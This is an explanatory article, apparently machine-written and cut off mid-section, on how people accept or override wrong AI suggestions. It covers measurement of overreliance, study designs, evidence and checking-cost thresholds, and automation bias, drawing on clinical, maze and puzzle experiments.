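# When people override wrong AI suggestions: differences by type of suggestion and by the evidence needed

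## What it means to override a suggestion, and how it is measured

A suggestion is any answer, label, score, edit or action that an AI system proposes and a person may accept or reject. Examples include diagnoses, drug doses, risk scores and lines of code. A person overrides a suggestion when they see it and then decide against it, either by keeping their own answer or by choosing a third. People override some kinds of wrong suggestion often and other kinds rarely, and researchers disagree about why.

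Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, faced a wrong AI suggestion while helping in the emergency department. An elderly woman had arrived with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The hospital's protocol required intravenous fluids after a flag, so the charge nurse told Hart to start them. Hart examined the patient and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not remove enough fluid, and he warned that the usual volume might overload her body and collect in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the order, but Hart refused to follow it.

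Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* presents a nurse's refusal of a wrong alert as good clinical judgment, and it probably was. But one case is weak evidence of skill at catching errors, since a nurse who refused every alert would have refused this one too. Distinguishing between the two nurses requires knowing how each responds to correct alerts.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

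A suggestion is right or wrong, and a person accepts or overrides it, which makes four outcomes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four. They recruited 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars and gave each of them 16 listings, with an AI verdict on screen that the asking price was reasonable or too high. They chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75% of them. As shares of all suggestions, the outcomes were:

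| | Person accepts | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion right (75%) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Suggestion wrong (25%) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

The override rate is the share of all suggestions, right and wrong, that people override. Here it is 30.5%, the sum of 20.8% (right suggestions overridden) and 9.7% (wrong suggestions overridden). Overreliance is the share of wrong suggestions that people accept, here 15.3 out of 25, or about 61%. Underreliance is the share of right suggestions that people override, here 20.8 out of 75, or about 28%. Discrimination is how much more often people override wrong suggestions than right ones. These participants overrode 39% of the wrong suggestions and 28% of the right ones, a small gap of 11 percentage points. Their final answers were right on about 64% of listings, compared with the 75% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion.

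The relation between the measures fits in one line. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong suggestions that people override, and *r* the share of right suggestions that people override. Then

override rate = *qw* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

The quantities *w* and *r* describe what people do, while *q* describes the AI. An override rate can therefore double because the AI got worse, even if its users behave exactly as before.

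A person can also override a wrong suggestion and still get the answer wrong. A physician choosing among a dozen diagnoses, for example, can reject one wrong diagnosis and settle on another. With only two options, as in the car task, rejecting the wrong one means choosing the right one.

The difference between *w* and *r* is easy to read, but many researchers prefer to use signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, which gives two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*), where *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is zero for someone who overrides right and wrong suggestions equally often, and about 1 for someone who overrides 69% of the wrong ones and 31% of the right ones. For the car buyers, it is about 0.3. The criterion, *c*, measures a person's general readiness to accept or reject suggestions, regardless of their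 quality. The sign of *c* depends on what a paper counts as a "hit". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which proposes tests of how well people check AI work, counts a corrected error, while *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counts an accepted right suggestion. The two conventions give the same *d*′ but opposite signs for *c*, so a reader who compares criteria across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

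*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) shows why the two numbers should be kept separate. In one experiment, doctors diagnosed a series of cases with a simulated AI and reported how much they trusted it after each one. Where their own first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Lower trust seems to have made them less willing to accept the AI's diagnoses in general, so they accepted fewer wrong ones but rejected more right ones. If only overreliance had been measured, the doctors would have appeared to judge better when they trusted the AI less.

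### Two study designs

To compute any of these rates, a researcher needs to know the right answer. It is harder to know what the person would have done without the AI.

In one design, people answer a question unaided, then see the suggestion, then give a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this two-step design. Four showed the suggestion from the start, and some of those also included a two-step version.

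*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical two-step study. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, saw the answer and sources given by an AI system called CORA, and could then revise their own answers. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study's reliance rates cover only cases where relying on the AI could change the outcome. Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of cases where they were wrong at first and CORA was right. They kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

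Researchers do not agree on that restriction. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten studies count every final answer, ten count only cases in which either the first answer or the suggestion is correct but not both, and two track whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The first two schemes differ when a person starts with a wrong answer, sees a wrong suggestion and ends up wrong. This counts as overreliance under the first scheme but is excluded under the second, because the person may have ended up wrong without the suggestion.

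It is common for people to be wrong already when they see a wrong AI suggestion. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and in 44 of those the physician was already wrong before seeing its answer. Leaving these cases out gives a cleaner measure of the AI's influence, but it also hides any harm the AI does by confirming a mistake that the physician might otherwise have caught on a second look.

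The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of cases. An appendix to the review divides instances of overreliance by all initial disagreements with the AI, including those where the AI was right. That rate falls as the AI becomes more accurate, even if people keep accepting the same share of its errors.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, because they hold that reliance has no meaning when the two already agree. They also object to judging each acceptance by its outcome. Accepting a suggestion that was likely to be right is a sound decision even if the suggestion turns out to be wrong, but the usual measures treat it the same as accepting one that was very unlikely to be right. Their alternative compares people's payoff with that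 of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides the shortfall into loss from following the AI too often or too seldom overall and loss from following it on the wrong occasions. This is fairer to users but much harder for researchers, who have to estimate what the ideal decision-maker would have known.

In the other design, people see the suggestion together with the case, as they do in most software. This avoids a problem with the two-step design, where answering first may change how people treat the suggestion. *Thinking Twice* (2026) has people answer unaided first to encourage reflection, on the hypothesis that they will then perform better than people who have the AI from the start. If that is right, two-step studies make people look more careful than they are at work.

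When people see the suggestion at once, nobody records a first answer, so some may make the AI's error without its help. Suppose 80% of those who see a wrong suggestion give the same wrong answer, as do 60% of a second group who never see it. The suggestion could have misled only the 40% who would not have given that answer anyway, and it misled about half of them, or 20% of the whole group. Without the second group, researchers could not tell this from a case in which everyone would have been right unaided and the suggestion misled all 80%. Mishra and colleagues gave the AI to every participant, so the 61% of wrong verdicts that people accepted must include some on prices they would have misjudged anyway. The 61% therefore overstates the AI's influence, though comparisons between versions of the display are still sound.

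Some simulated consultations with clinicians include an unassisted comparison group, as does *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which randomly assigned participants to four forms of AI help or to none and measured sensitivity and criterion separately in each. Such a group can also reveal behavior that counting acceptances would miss. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants declined to judge in 35% of answers without AI advice and 1% with it. Many of the people who accepted wrong advice would probably have declined to judge without it, rather than given a right answer.

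Berger and colleagues used both designs in a reanalysis of ten datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. Where people had answered first, the researchers observed acceptance directly. Elsewhere, they inferred it from an unassisted group, with much the same arithmetic as in the example above. When people disagreed with the AI, they overrode 80% of its wrong suggestions and 66% of its right ones, a gap of 14 percentage points. The physicians in the CORA study overrode only 65% of wrong suggestions, but their gap was 29 points, so the people in the ten datasets were no better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones. The comparison is rough because the physicians' 65% rests on only 48 cases, but it shows that a group can override many wrong suggestions by overriding most suggestions, without being good at spotting the wrong ones.

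When the suggestion is a number, people can also accept part of it. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves from the first estimate divided by the distance between that estimate and the suggestion. Someone who first estimates 20, sees 40 and settles on 30 has a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a mean of 0.51. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the suggestion, because the divisor is zero, so the pathology researchers had to drop those cases. Guo and colleagues point to the same problem.

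### Sorting suggestions into categories

Studies sort AI suggestions in four ways to test whether people override some kinds more than others.

Some studies sort their results by subject. Chanda and colleagues, for example, break theirs down by type of clinical question and by family of skin disease. Other studies separate false alarms from misses, which matters because an AI often makes one of these errors more than the other. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues reanalyzed, ChatGPT fact-checked headlines. It recognized 90% of false headlines as false, but it called 20% of true headlines false and was unsure about another 65%. Users who wanted to catch its mistakes mainly needed to question its judgments of true headlines.

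A third way is to sort by part of the output. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work showing that clinicians accept an AI's findings on an image more readily than its synthesis of those findings. Hart's case has the same structure. The woman may well have had sepsis, but Hart objected to the treatment that followed from the flag.

The last way is by risk, meaning how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Raees and Papangelis expect people to rely on the AI less when a mistake would mean an unprofessional email to their boss than when it would mean a misjudged tweet. Financial stakes had some effect of this kind in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, raising refusals to judge from 1% to 7% among people who had the AI's advice.

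These sortings overlap. A missed melanoma is a subject, a direction of error and a high risk all at once, so a finding about "high-risk suggestions" may really be a finding about misses. Categories also differ in how often the AI is wrong, and that alone can reverse a comparison. Take two categories of 200 suggestions each:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions | 20 | 100 |
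| Wrong ones that users override | 12 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Right ones that users override | 9 of 180 (5%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |
| Override rate | 21 of 200 (10.5%) | 35 of 200 (17.5%) |
| Wrong ones that users accept | 8 | 70 |

B has the higher override rate only because its AI is wrong five times as often. Its users catch half as large a share of the errors as users in A. If the AI were wrong as often in A as in B, users in A would override 32.5% of suggestions, nearly twice the rate in B. The share of overrides that were justified is also misleading. It is 57% in A and 86% in B, again because the AI in B makes more errors. A company that logs only how often its users accept suggestions cannot tell A from B. It has to check a sample of suggestions, including accepted ones, against the right answer.

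What then needs explaining is why *w*, the share of wrong suggestions that people override, should be 60% in one category and 30% in another. There are three main explanations:

- People weigh the evidence against a suggestion and the cost of getting more, and they override once the evidence passes a threshold that depends on what each kind of mistake would cost.
- A displayed suggestion replaces people's own judgment, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias, so they stop looking for the information that would expose the error.
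- People go by what they believe AI is good at, and they override it most on the subjects and tasks where they expect it to fail, whether or not it does.

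## The view that people weigh evidence and the cost of getting it

If people weigh evidence and the effort of getting it, they should catch few errors in categories where errors leave little trace, checking is slow, or a mistake does little harm. Adam Hart's refusal fits this view well because the catheter was in plain sight and the stakes were high.

Put so loosely, the view fits almost anything. Two formulas make it definite enough to be wrong.

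### When to override

Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion of this category is right, before the user looks at the details of the case. Let *L* be how many times more likely the evidence from those details is if the suggestion is wrong than if it is right. When *L* is 1, the evidence favors neither possibility. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the odds that the suggestion is wrong as *L* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

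Overriding a right suggestion brings a loss *R*, and accepting a wrong one brings a loss *W*. The expected loss from accepting is *W* times the probability that the suggestion is wrong, and the expected loss from overriding is *R* times the probability that it is right. Overriding is better when the odds that the suggestion is wrong exceed *R*/*W*, which rearranges to:

override when *L* > [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (*R*/*W*).

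The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. If the two losses are equal, it is 19 for an AI that is right 95% of the time and about 2.3 for one that is right 70% of the time. For example, suppose the first AI makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. If a warning sign appears in 2% of the right ones and 38% of the wrong ones, *L* is 19. The sign then appears in 19 right suggestions and 19 wrong ones, so a suggestion with the sign is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the loss from accepting a wrong suggestion is ten times the loss from overriding a right one, the threshold falls from 19 to 1.9.

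Thresholds alone can produce large differences in the share of errors that people catch. Suppose that users in three categories can all tell wrong suggestions from right ones equally well, with a sensitivity *d*′ of 2, and that they apply the rule exactly:

| AI is right | Losses | Threshold | Wrong suggestions overridden | Right suggestions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Equal | 19 | 32% | 0.7% |
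| 70% | Equal | 2.3 | 72% | 8% |
| 95% | *W* is ten times *R* | 1.9 | 75% | 9% |

Users in both categories have equally good evidence, and those in the first category are making the best possible use of it. A researcher who saw only the 32% and the 72% might wrongly conclude that they were not paying attention.

The rule also limits what the view can explain. In the invented categories A and B from the previous section, the AI was right 90% of the time in A and 50% in B, so with equal losses the threshold is 9 in A and 1 in B. Users should therefore catch a larger share of the errors in B, but they caught 60% in A and 30% in B. The view can explain this only if errors in B are harder to see or do less harm when let through, and researchers can check both.

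Real people can also depart far from the rule. The car buyers in the previous section had an AI that was right 75% of the time, which puts the threshold at 3 if both mistakes are equally bad, and their sensitivity was only about 0.3. Evidence that weak rarely reaches the threshold. If it follows a normal curve, as is usually assumed, they should have overridden fewer than one verdict in a thousand, but they overrode 30%. Either they thought the AI was much worse than it was, or they gave their own impressions far too much weight.

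The rule holds as stated only if whoever overrides a wrong suggestion ends up with the right answer, which may not happen when there are more than two options. Let *a* be the chance that the user's alternative is right when the suggestion is wrong, and suppose that a wrong alternative does as much harm as the wrong suggestion would have. Overriding a wrong suggestion then prevents the loss *W* only in a share *a* of cases, so the threshold becomes [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × *R*/(*aW*). If *a* is one half, the threshold of 19 doubles to 38. It rises further if the alternative could do more harm than the suggestion, as when a physician rejects a useless drug and picks a dangerous one.

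Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, use two imaginary people, Avery and Blake, to show how much the result of overriding wrong AI suggestions depends on the person's own accuracy. Both sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. They can always tell whether it is right, and they answer for themselves when it is wrong. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 82% with the AI. Blake, who is right 50% of the time alone, reaches 55%, and so still gets nearly half the images wrong despite overriding every wrong suggestion.

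Like Guo and colleagues, Fok and Weld argue for judging reliance by what a person could expect at the time. That expectation can differ between categories of suggestion from the same AI system. A user who knows that the system rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and scrutinize only the negative ones. Similarly, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they have learned that it tends to err there, which amounts to using a separate *p* for snow in the formula.

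### When to check

Often the user does not yet have the evidence, and getting it takes time. Take someone who would otherwise accept a suggestion. A check helps only if the suggestion is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*, and only if the check exposes the error, which has probability *d*. In that case it saves *W*. So:

check when the cost is below (1 − *p*) × *d* × *W*.

Suppose that an undetected error takes an hour to fix later and that a check catches 80% of errors. Checking a suggestion then saves an average of 2.4 minutes of later work if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 14.4 minutes if it is right 70% of the time. If a check takes five minutes, a user who checks only when the expected saving is greater than the time spent will never check the first type of suggestion, and so will catch none of its errors by checking, but will always check the second type and catch 80% of its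 errors. A small difference in checking time or accuracy can therefore produce a very large difference in overreliance.

The formula leaves out the work of redoing a task after a check finds an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this work in a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI. In the model, a worker who detects an error must redo the task in full. If that takes 20 minutes, finding the error saves 40 minutes instead of 60, so the check is worth 1.6 minutes in the first category and 9.6 in the second.

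Weak evidence matters more for checking than for overriding. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and something about a suggestion looks slightly off, with an *L* of 5. Overriding would require an *L* of 19, but an *L* of 5 still raises the probability of an error from 5% to about 21%, and the value of the check from 2.4 minutes to 10. A person who follows both rules will often respond to a mild suspicion by looking further, so a study that records only final decisions can miss when the evidence had its effect.

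The effort needed to check an answer depends heavily on the kind of answer. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, which nobody knows how to solve quickly, although anyone can quickly confirm a solution once they have it. Similarly, finding the way out of a maze may require a long search, but following a marked path takes seconds. A sentence from a trusted source can settle where Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review cannot settle whether the review is favorable, because the reviewer may praise the special effects and then call the film terrible.

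Some wrong suggestions can also be easier to check than their opposites. If an AI marks a path out of a maze that has no exit, the user can easily see that the path runs through a wall, although this does not prove that there is no exit. If the AI wrongly reports that there is no exit, the user has to search the whole maze to catch the error. Medical images may be similar, since a false alarm marks a spot to inspect, while a miss leaves the entire image to search. If so, clinicians could override many false alarms and few misses even if they trusted the AI equally in both cases.

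To support their argument, Fok and Weld listed 29 experimental tasks in which people made decisions with the help of an AI and an explanation. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Twenty-one of the other 24 tasks showed no such gain. In the remaining three, the AI's answer and stated confidence produced the gain without any explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

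The effort of checking may also add up over a day's work. *PA-User* (2026) simulates someone reading human- and AI-written content. The simulated user has a limited budget of effort, uses more of it on harder checks, and stops checking when too little is left. The user keeps a separate estimate of reliability for each subject and source, and learns more from an item after checking it than after accepting it unchecked. The simulation isn't evidence about people, but it points to a problem for the view. People who rarely check a category have little chance to find out that their *p* for it is wrong, and some don't learn even when outcomes contradict them, as the physicians in the next section show.

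### Prior belief and updating

The override rule assumes that people combine their own belief with the AI's suggestion roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, examined how people actually combine the two. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI's suggestion, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. This produced 60,252 pairs of beliefs from before and after the advice. The AI was right about 76% of the photographs.

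Participants left their belief unchanged in 78.6% of cases, mostly where the AI agreed with them. When it disagreed, participants who had seemed nearly sure changed their beliefs the most, and by more than Bayes' rule implies, while those who had been unsure changed theirs by less than it implies. One group had put the chance that someone was over 21 at 10% or less, with an average of 2.5%, before seeing the AI suggest "over 21". Given how often the AI made that suggestion for people on each side of 21, Bayes' rule would raise a belief of 2.5% to about 7%, but the group's average rose to 32%. Participants who started between 40% and 50% should have moved by about 24 percentage points but moved by only 8.

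This does not prove that they were irrational, because the Bayesian figures assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to what the participant saw in the face. Someone who thinks the AI would contradict an obvious impression only if it had detected something important could reasonably change their estimate a lot. Kovach and colleagues show that if such assumptions are allowed, Bayes' rule can explain any change except a move away from complete certainty. They treat the large shifts from extreme beliefs as evidence against even this flexible version. But that argument takes a report of 0% literally, and a participant who spends four seconds on a face may mean only "very unlikely".

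The departure from the Bayesian belief matters most for overriding when the losses are unequal. With equal losses, a participant who gave the AI's suggestion the average 32% chance of being right would still override it, because 32% is below one half. If overriding a right suggestion led to three times the loss of accepting a wrong one, the same participant would accept the suggestion, whereas someone at the Bayesian 7% would still override it.

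Half of the participants learned the AI's accuracy beforehand, including how often it was right for people over and under 21. They updated in much the same way as the others, but this doesn't show that *p* has no influence, because the information had barely changed what people believed. Afterwards, the informed group put the AI's overall accuracy at 68% on average and the uninformed group at 67%. Differences between individuals fit the view better. Participants who thought the AI more accurate gave its suggestions more weight, and those more confident in their own first beliefs gave them less.

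Prior belief has an even clearer effect when the AI agrees with it. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people choose a diagnosis for written descriptions of symptoms and then hear an AI's spoken suggestion. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers call this confirmation bias, but the difference alone does not establish a bias, because someone who weighs evidence has no reason to drop an answer that has just gained support. The researchers did not score any diagnosis as correct, so the study cannot show whether the changes were improvements. Still, the 1.2% rate suggests why an AI's errors are so hard to correct when the user already shares them. The evidence against the suggestion would have to come from the user, who has just weighed the case and reached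 the same conclusion.

### Errors with and without warning signs

If people respond to evidence, they should reject wrong suggestions more often when they can see signs of an error. Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, tested this with image-recognition models that are now old. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to judge which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. They chose the questions so that half of the models' suggestions were wrong, and classed the wrong ones as "normal" or "abnormal". For animals, an error was abnormal if the model had given both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities. For crowds, it was abnormal if a photograph was dark, blurry or otherwise marred.

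| Suggestions that participants rejected | Right | Wrong, normal | Wrong, abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9.3% | 15.4% | 28.4% |
| Crowds | 9.6% | 30.3% | 40.6% |

These figures don't clearly show that people reject implausible errors and accept plausible ones, because "jaguar" is never an absurd answer to a picture of a leopard, and the label "abnormal" referred to the model's output or the quality of the picture. The animal result is especially hard to interpret because participants could learn of the low probabilities only from a video, and those who watched it did not reject the abnormal suggestions more often overall. Perhaps the pictures that confused the model also looked odd to people. Participants who knew more about mathematics and machine learning tended to reject more of these suggestions after the video, but most of the differences were too small to be reliable.

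The larger puzzle is why people accepted so many of the errors. Participants answered 72% of the crowd questions correctly without suggestions, and their accuracy fell by 36 percentage points when they saw wrong suggestions. Suresh and colleagues concluded that people trust these models when they should not.

Under the override rule, accepting the models' suggestions was more reasonable than it looked. A person who is right 72% of the time and disagrees with the model has evidence with an *L* of 72/28, or about 2.6. On ordinary test pairs, the crowd model was right between 72% and 93% of the time, depending on the source of the photographs. With equal losses, that puts the threshold between 2.6 and about 13. For animals, *L* was only 1.4, and the threshold was between 2.6 and about 8. A participant with typical evidence who knew the models' normal accuracy therefore had little reason to override.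 Accepting looked foolish because the researchers had raised the share of wrong suggestions to one half, which participants could not easily have known. The rule also fits the difference between the tasks, since people had better evidence of their own about crowds and rejected more of the wrong suggestions there.

One result in the same experiment counts against this defense. Some participants watched a video that gave the model's accuracy on the type of picture in front of them, but how closely they followed the model was unrelated to that figure. Under the rule, participants should demand about five times as much evidence when the model is right 93% of the time as when it is right 72% of the time. People may have behaved sensibly on average without adjusting for the model's accuracy in this way.

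### Changing the cost of a check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) directly varied the effort needed to check an AI's suggestion. In five experiments, 731 paid online participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the path to it. When the AI was wrong, its path crossed a wall, so anyone who followed it to that point could be certain of the error. The experiments therefore test how people decide whether to check a suggestion far more than how much evidence they need to reject it.

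The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Among participants who saw only the suggested exit, overreliance was higher in medium mazes (25 by 25 cells) than in easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the path made no difference to overreliance in easy mazes, which people could solve quickly anyway, but reduced it in hard ones (50 by 50). The researchers had predicted these results. They had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes but did not find a clear one. They suggest that medium mazes were too easy for the saving in effort to matter. They may be right, but their framework does not specify how large the saving has to be, so they could not have used it to predict where the effect would begin.

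The second experiment is the most persuasive. Participants saw either a highlighted path or the same path written out in words, such as "left, up, right". Both versions contained the evidence needed to expose an error, but matching the words to the maze took far more work. People accepted more of the wrong suggestions when they had the words, in both medium and hard mazes. In a further comparison, there was no difference between having the words and having no path. This result is hard to explain with a theory based only on the evidence on the screen, because the highlighted and written paths provided the same evidence.

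In the third experiment, the path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, each with about three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent. The blue line also marked the error, so people didn't have to check the path themselves. Even so, a result near zero is hard to reconcile with the idea that people follow whatever an AI displays.

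In the fourth experiment, overreliance fell when the reward for a correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. Under the checking rule, if the AI is right about 80% of the time and a check always exposes an error, a check was worth 0.2 cents at the low reward and 10 cents at the high one. At the base pay of $4 for 20 minutes, participants earned those amounts in less than a second and in half a minute. The first three experiments paid nothing extra for correct answers, so a check had no monetary value, yet many participants clearly made the effort to check. They must have cared about being right, or enjoyed the mazes, as a few of them said. *W* has to include these motives, which nobody measured.

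In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much people valued the effort the path saved, without relying on how many errors they accepted. Participants could do a maze with the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits, or with the path as well for fewer credits, and the researchers adjusted the offer until each person was roughly indifferent between the two. People gave up about 17 credits more for the path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written one. The preference for highlighted paths matched the other experiments, but the result for medium mazes fits less well with the first experiment, where a different group did not clearly catch more errors in those mazes when they had the path.

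A maze is an unusually favorable setting for this view. It has one right answer, requires no expertise and carries no risk. The simulated AI also accurately described its own mistake every time, which gave people a clearer view of the error than professionals usually get.

### Prediction or redescription

The view can easily become circular because its formulas contain so many quantities. A researcher might say that people accepted a wrong suggestion because the cost of checking it was too high, when the only sign of that cost is that they accepted it. A researcher who infers the cost, the losses or the strength of the evidence from the override rate can fit any rate.

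Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, show how the problem arises in practice. They collected questions from nine sources, including long stories, logic puzzles and conversations with deceptive AI assistants. In one condition, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The main comparison covers 122 of the questions on which the AI was least confident. These came from only eight of the sources because the AI had answered almost every question from the ninth correctly.

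| Accuracy of participants | Unaided | With two AI answers | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3, not significant |

Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when the AI was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues interpret the uneven gains as a sign of overreliance. Some unevenness was inevitable, however, because the right answer was always on the screen when the AI was right and often missing when it was wrong. Only one of the gains is statistically significant, but that does not mean the two gains differ significantly from each other. A rough calculation from the published margins of error gives a *p*-value of about 0.09 for the difference.

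Overriding more often would not have helped much either. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Those who adopted one were right 22.0% of the time, presumably because the AI's second answer was sometimes correct. In the amended override rule, an *a* of 28.9% makes the evidence threshold about three and a half times as high. These participants were not specialists, and they would have gotten many of the questions wrong with or without an AI.

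The researchers read through the questions to explain the results, and concluded that the main factor was how much effort checking took. Suggestions helped when they made the right answer easier to verify, for example by telling someone what to look for in a long story. They did harm when checking was tedious, as with a deeply nested logical expression, because people were then tempted to accept a wrong answer without checking it.

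The account is plausible, but the researchers formed it after they knew the outcomes, and it rules out little. Of the questions on long stories, ten were in the group where participants adopted a correct suggestion, and seven were in the group where they failed to adopt one. Checking an answer should have taken about the same effort in both groups, because the texts were of the same kind. The researchers explain the ten by the effort of checking, and for the other seven they propose that readers had already formed a strong opinion. Either factor may well have had an effect, but an account that can use whichever one suits the result would have fitted any other split equally well.

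To make this view predictive, a researcher would first have to measure how long it takes to check each suggestion. One group could be timed as they verify the suggestions, while a second group decides whether to accept them. It would count against the view if the second group were no more likely to accept the errors that took the first group longest to find.

Fok and Weld make another testable prediction. Suppose a user has to decide which of a maze's three exits has the shortest path, and an AI names one exit and draws the path to it. They expect this to help little, because the user would still have to find the other two paths. If the AI named the same exit but drew the shortest path to each of the three, the user could compare them at a glance, and they expect people with the AI to do better than either could alone.

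## The view that a displayed suggestion replaces people's own judgment

On this view, people often stop looking at the evidence once an answer is on the screen, so they don't weigh facts that would expose an error, even when those facts are in plain view or could be found in a few seconds.

Accepting a wrong suggestion does not by itself show that the suggestion replaced a person's own judgment. The person may have checked it and made a mistake, or decided that checking was not worth the effort. The evidence is more persuasive if people do worse with a wrong suggestion than they would have done alone, even though checking it would have taken almost no effort.

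### Automation bias and cognitive surrender

In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in research on pilots and automated cockpit aids. They distinguished two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong prompt, such as shutting down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning even though the other instruments look normal. An error of omission is missing a problem because no prompt appeared, such as overlooking a real fault when no warning light came on.

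Researchers often describe overreliance as errors of commission, according to a short history in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). These are easier to count than errors of omission because a person visibly accepts or overrides each wrong suggestion. Errors of omission leave no such record, so override rates don't include them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, argue that chatbots encourage what they call cognitive surrender, in which people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own. This is broader than using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps thinking about the problem.

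They tested this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Anyone who thinks to check the tempting answer can do so in seconds.

In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People working alone got 46% right. Those with the chatbot got 71% right when it was set to answer correctly and 32% when it was set to answer wrongly, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it, they overrode 20% of its wrong answers and 7% of its right ones.

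The chatbot caused only some of the errors that people accepted. People working alone also got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably mostly by giving the same tempting answer. If those who consulted the chatbot would otherwise have done as well as those working alone, its wrong answers lowered their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%. In that case, it misled about three in five of the people who would have solved the puzzle and caused about a third of the wrong answers that people accepted.

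Across their three experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73% of the cases in which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer as surrender and 20% as cognitive offloading, their term for strategic use of a tool. But they sorted the cases by outcome, counting every accepted error as surrender and every successful correction as offloading. Someone who worked through a puzzle carefully and still fell for the tempting answer would count as having surrendered.

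In their third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants overrode 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group that got neither payment nor feedback. They also overrode fewer of its right answers, 8% compared with 12%. Many people in the other group could presumably have caught errors that they let through. The feedback may have mattered as much as the money, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. In the second experiment, a 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

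### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Someone who cannot solve a puzzle may also prefer to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro gave people that option in five experiments. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that text on the internet rarely mentions so that their language model would make up an answer, and its advice was almost always wrong.

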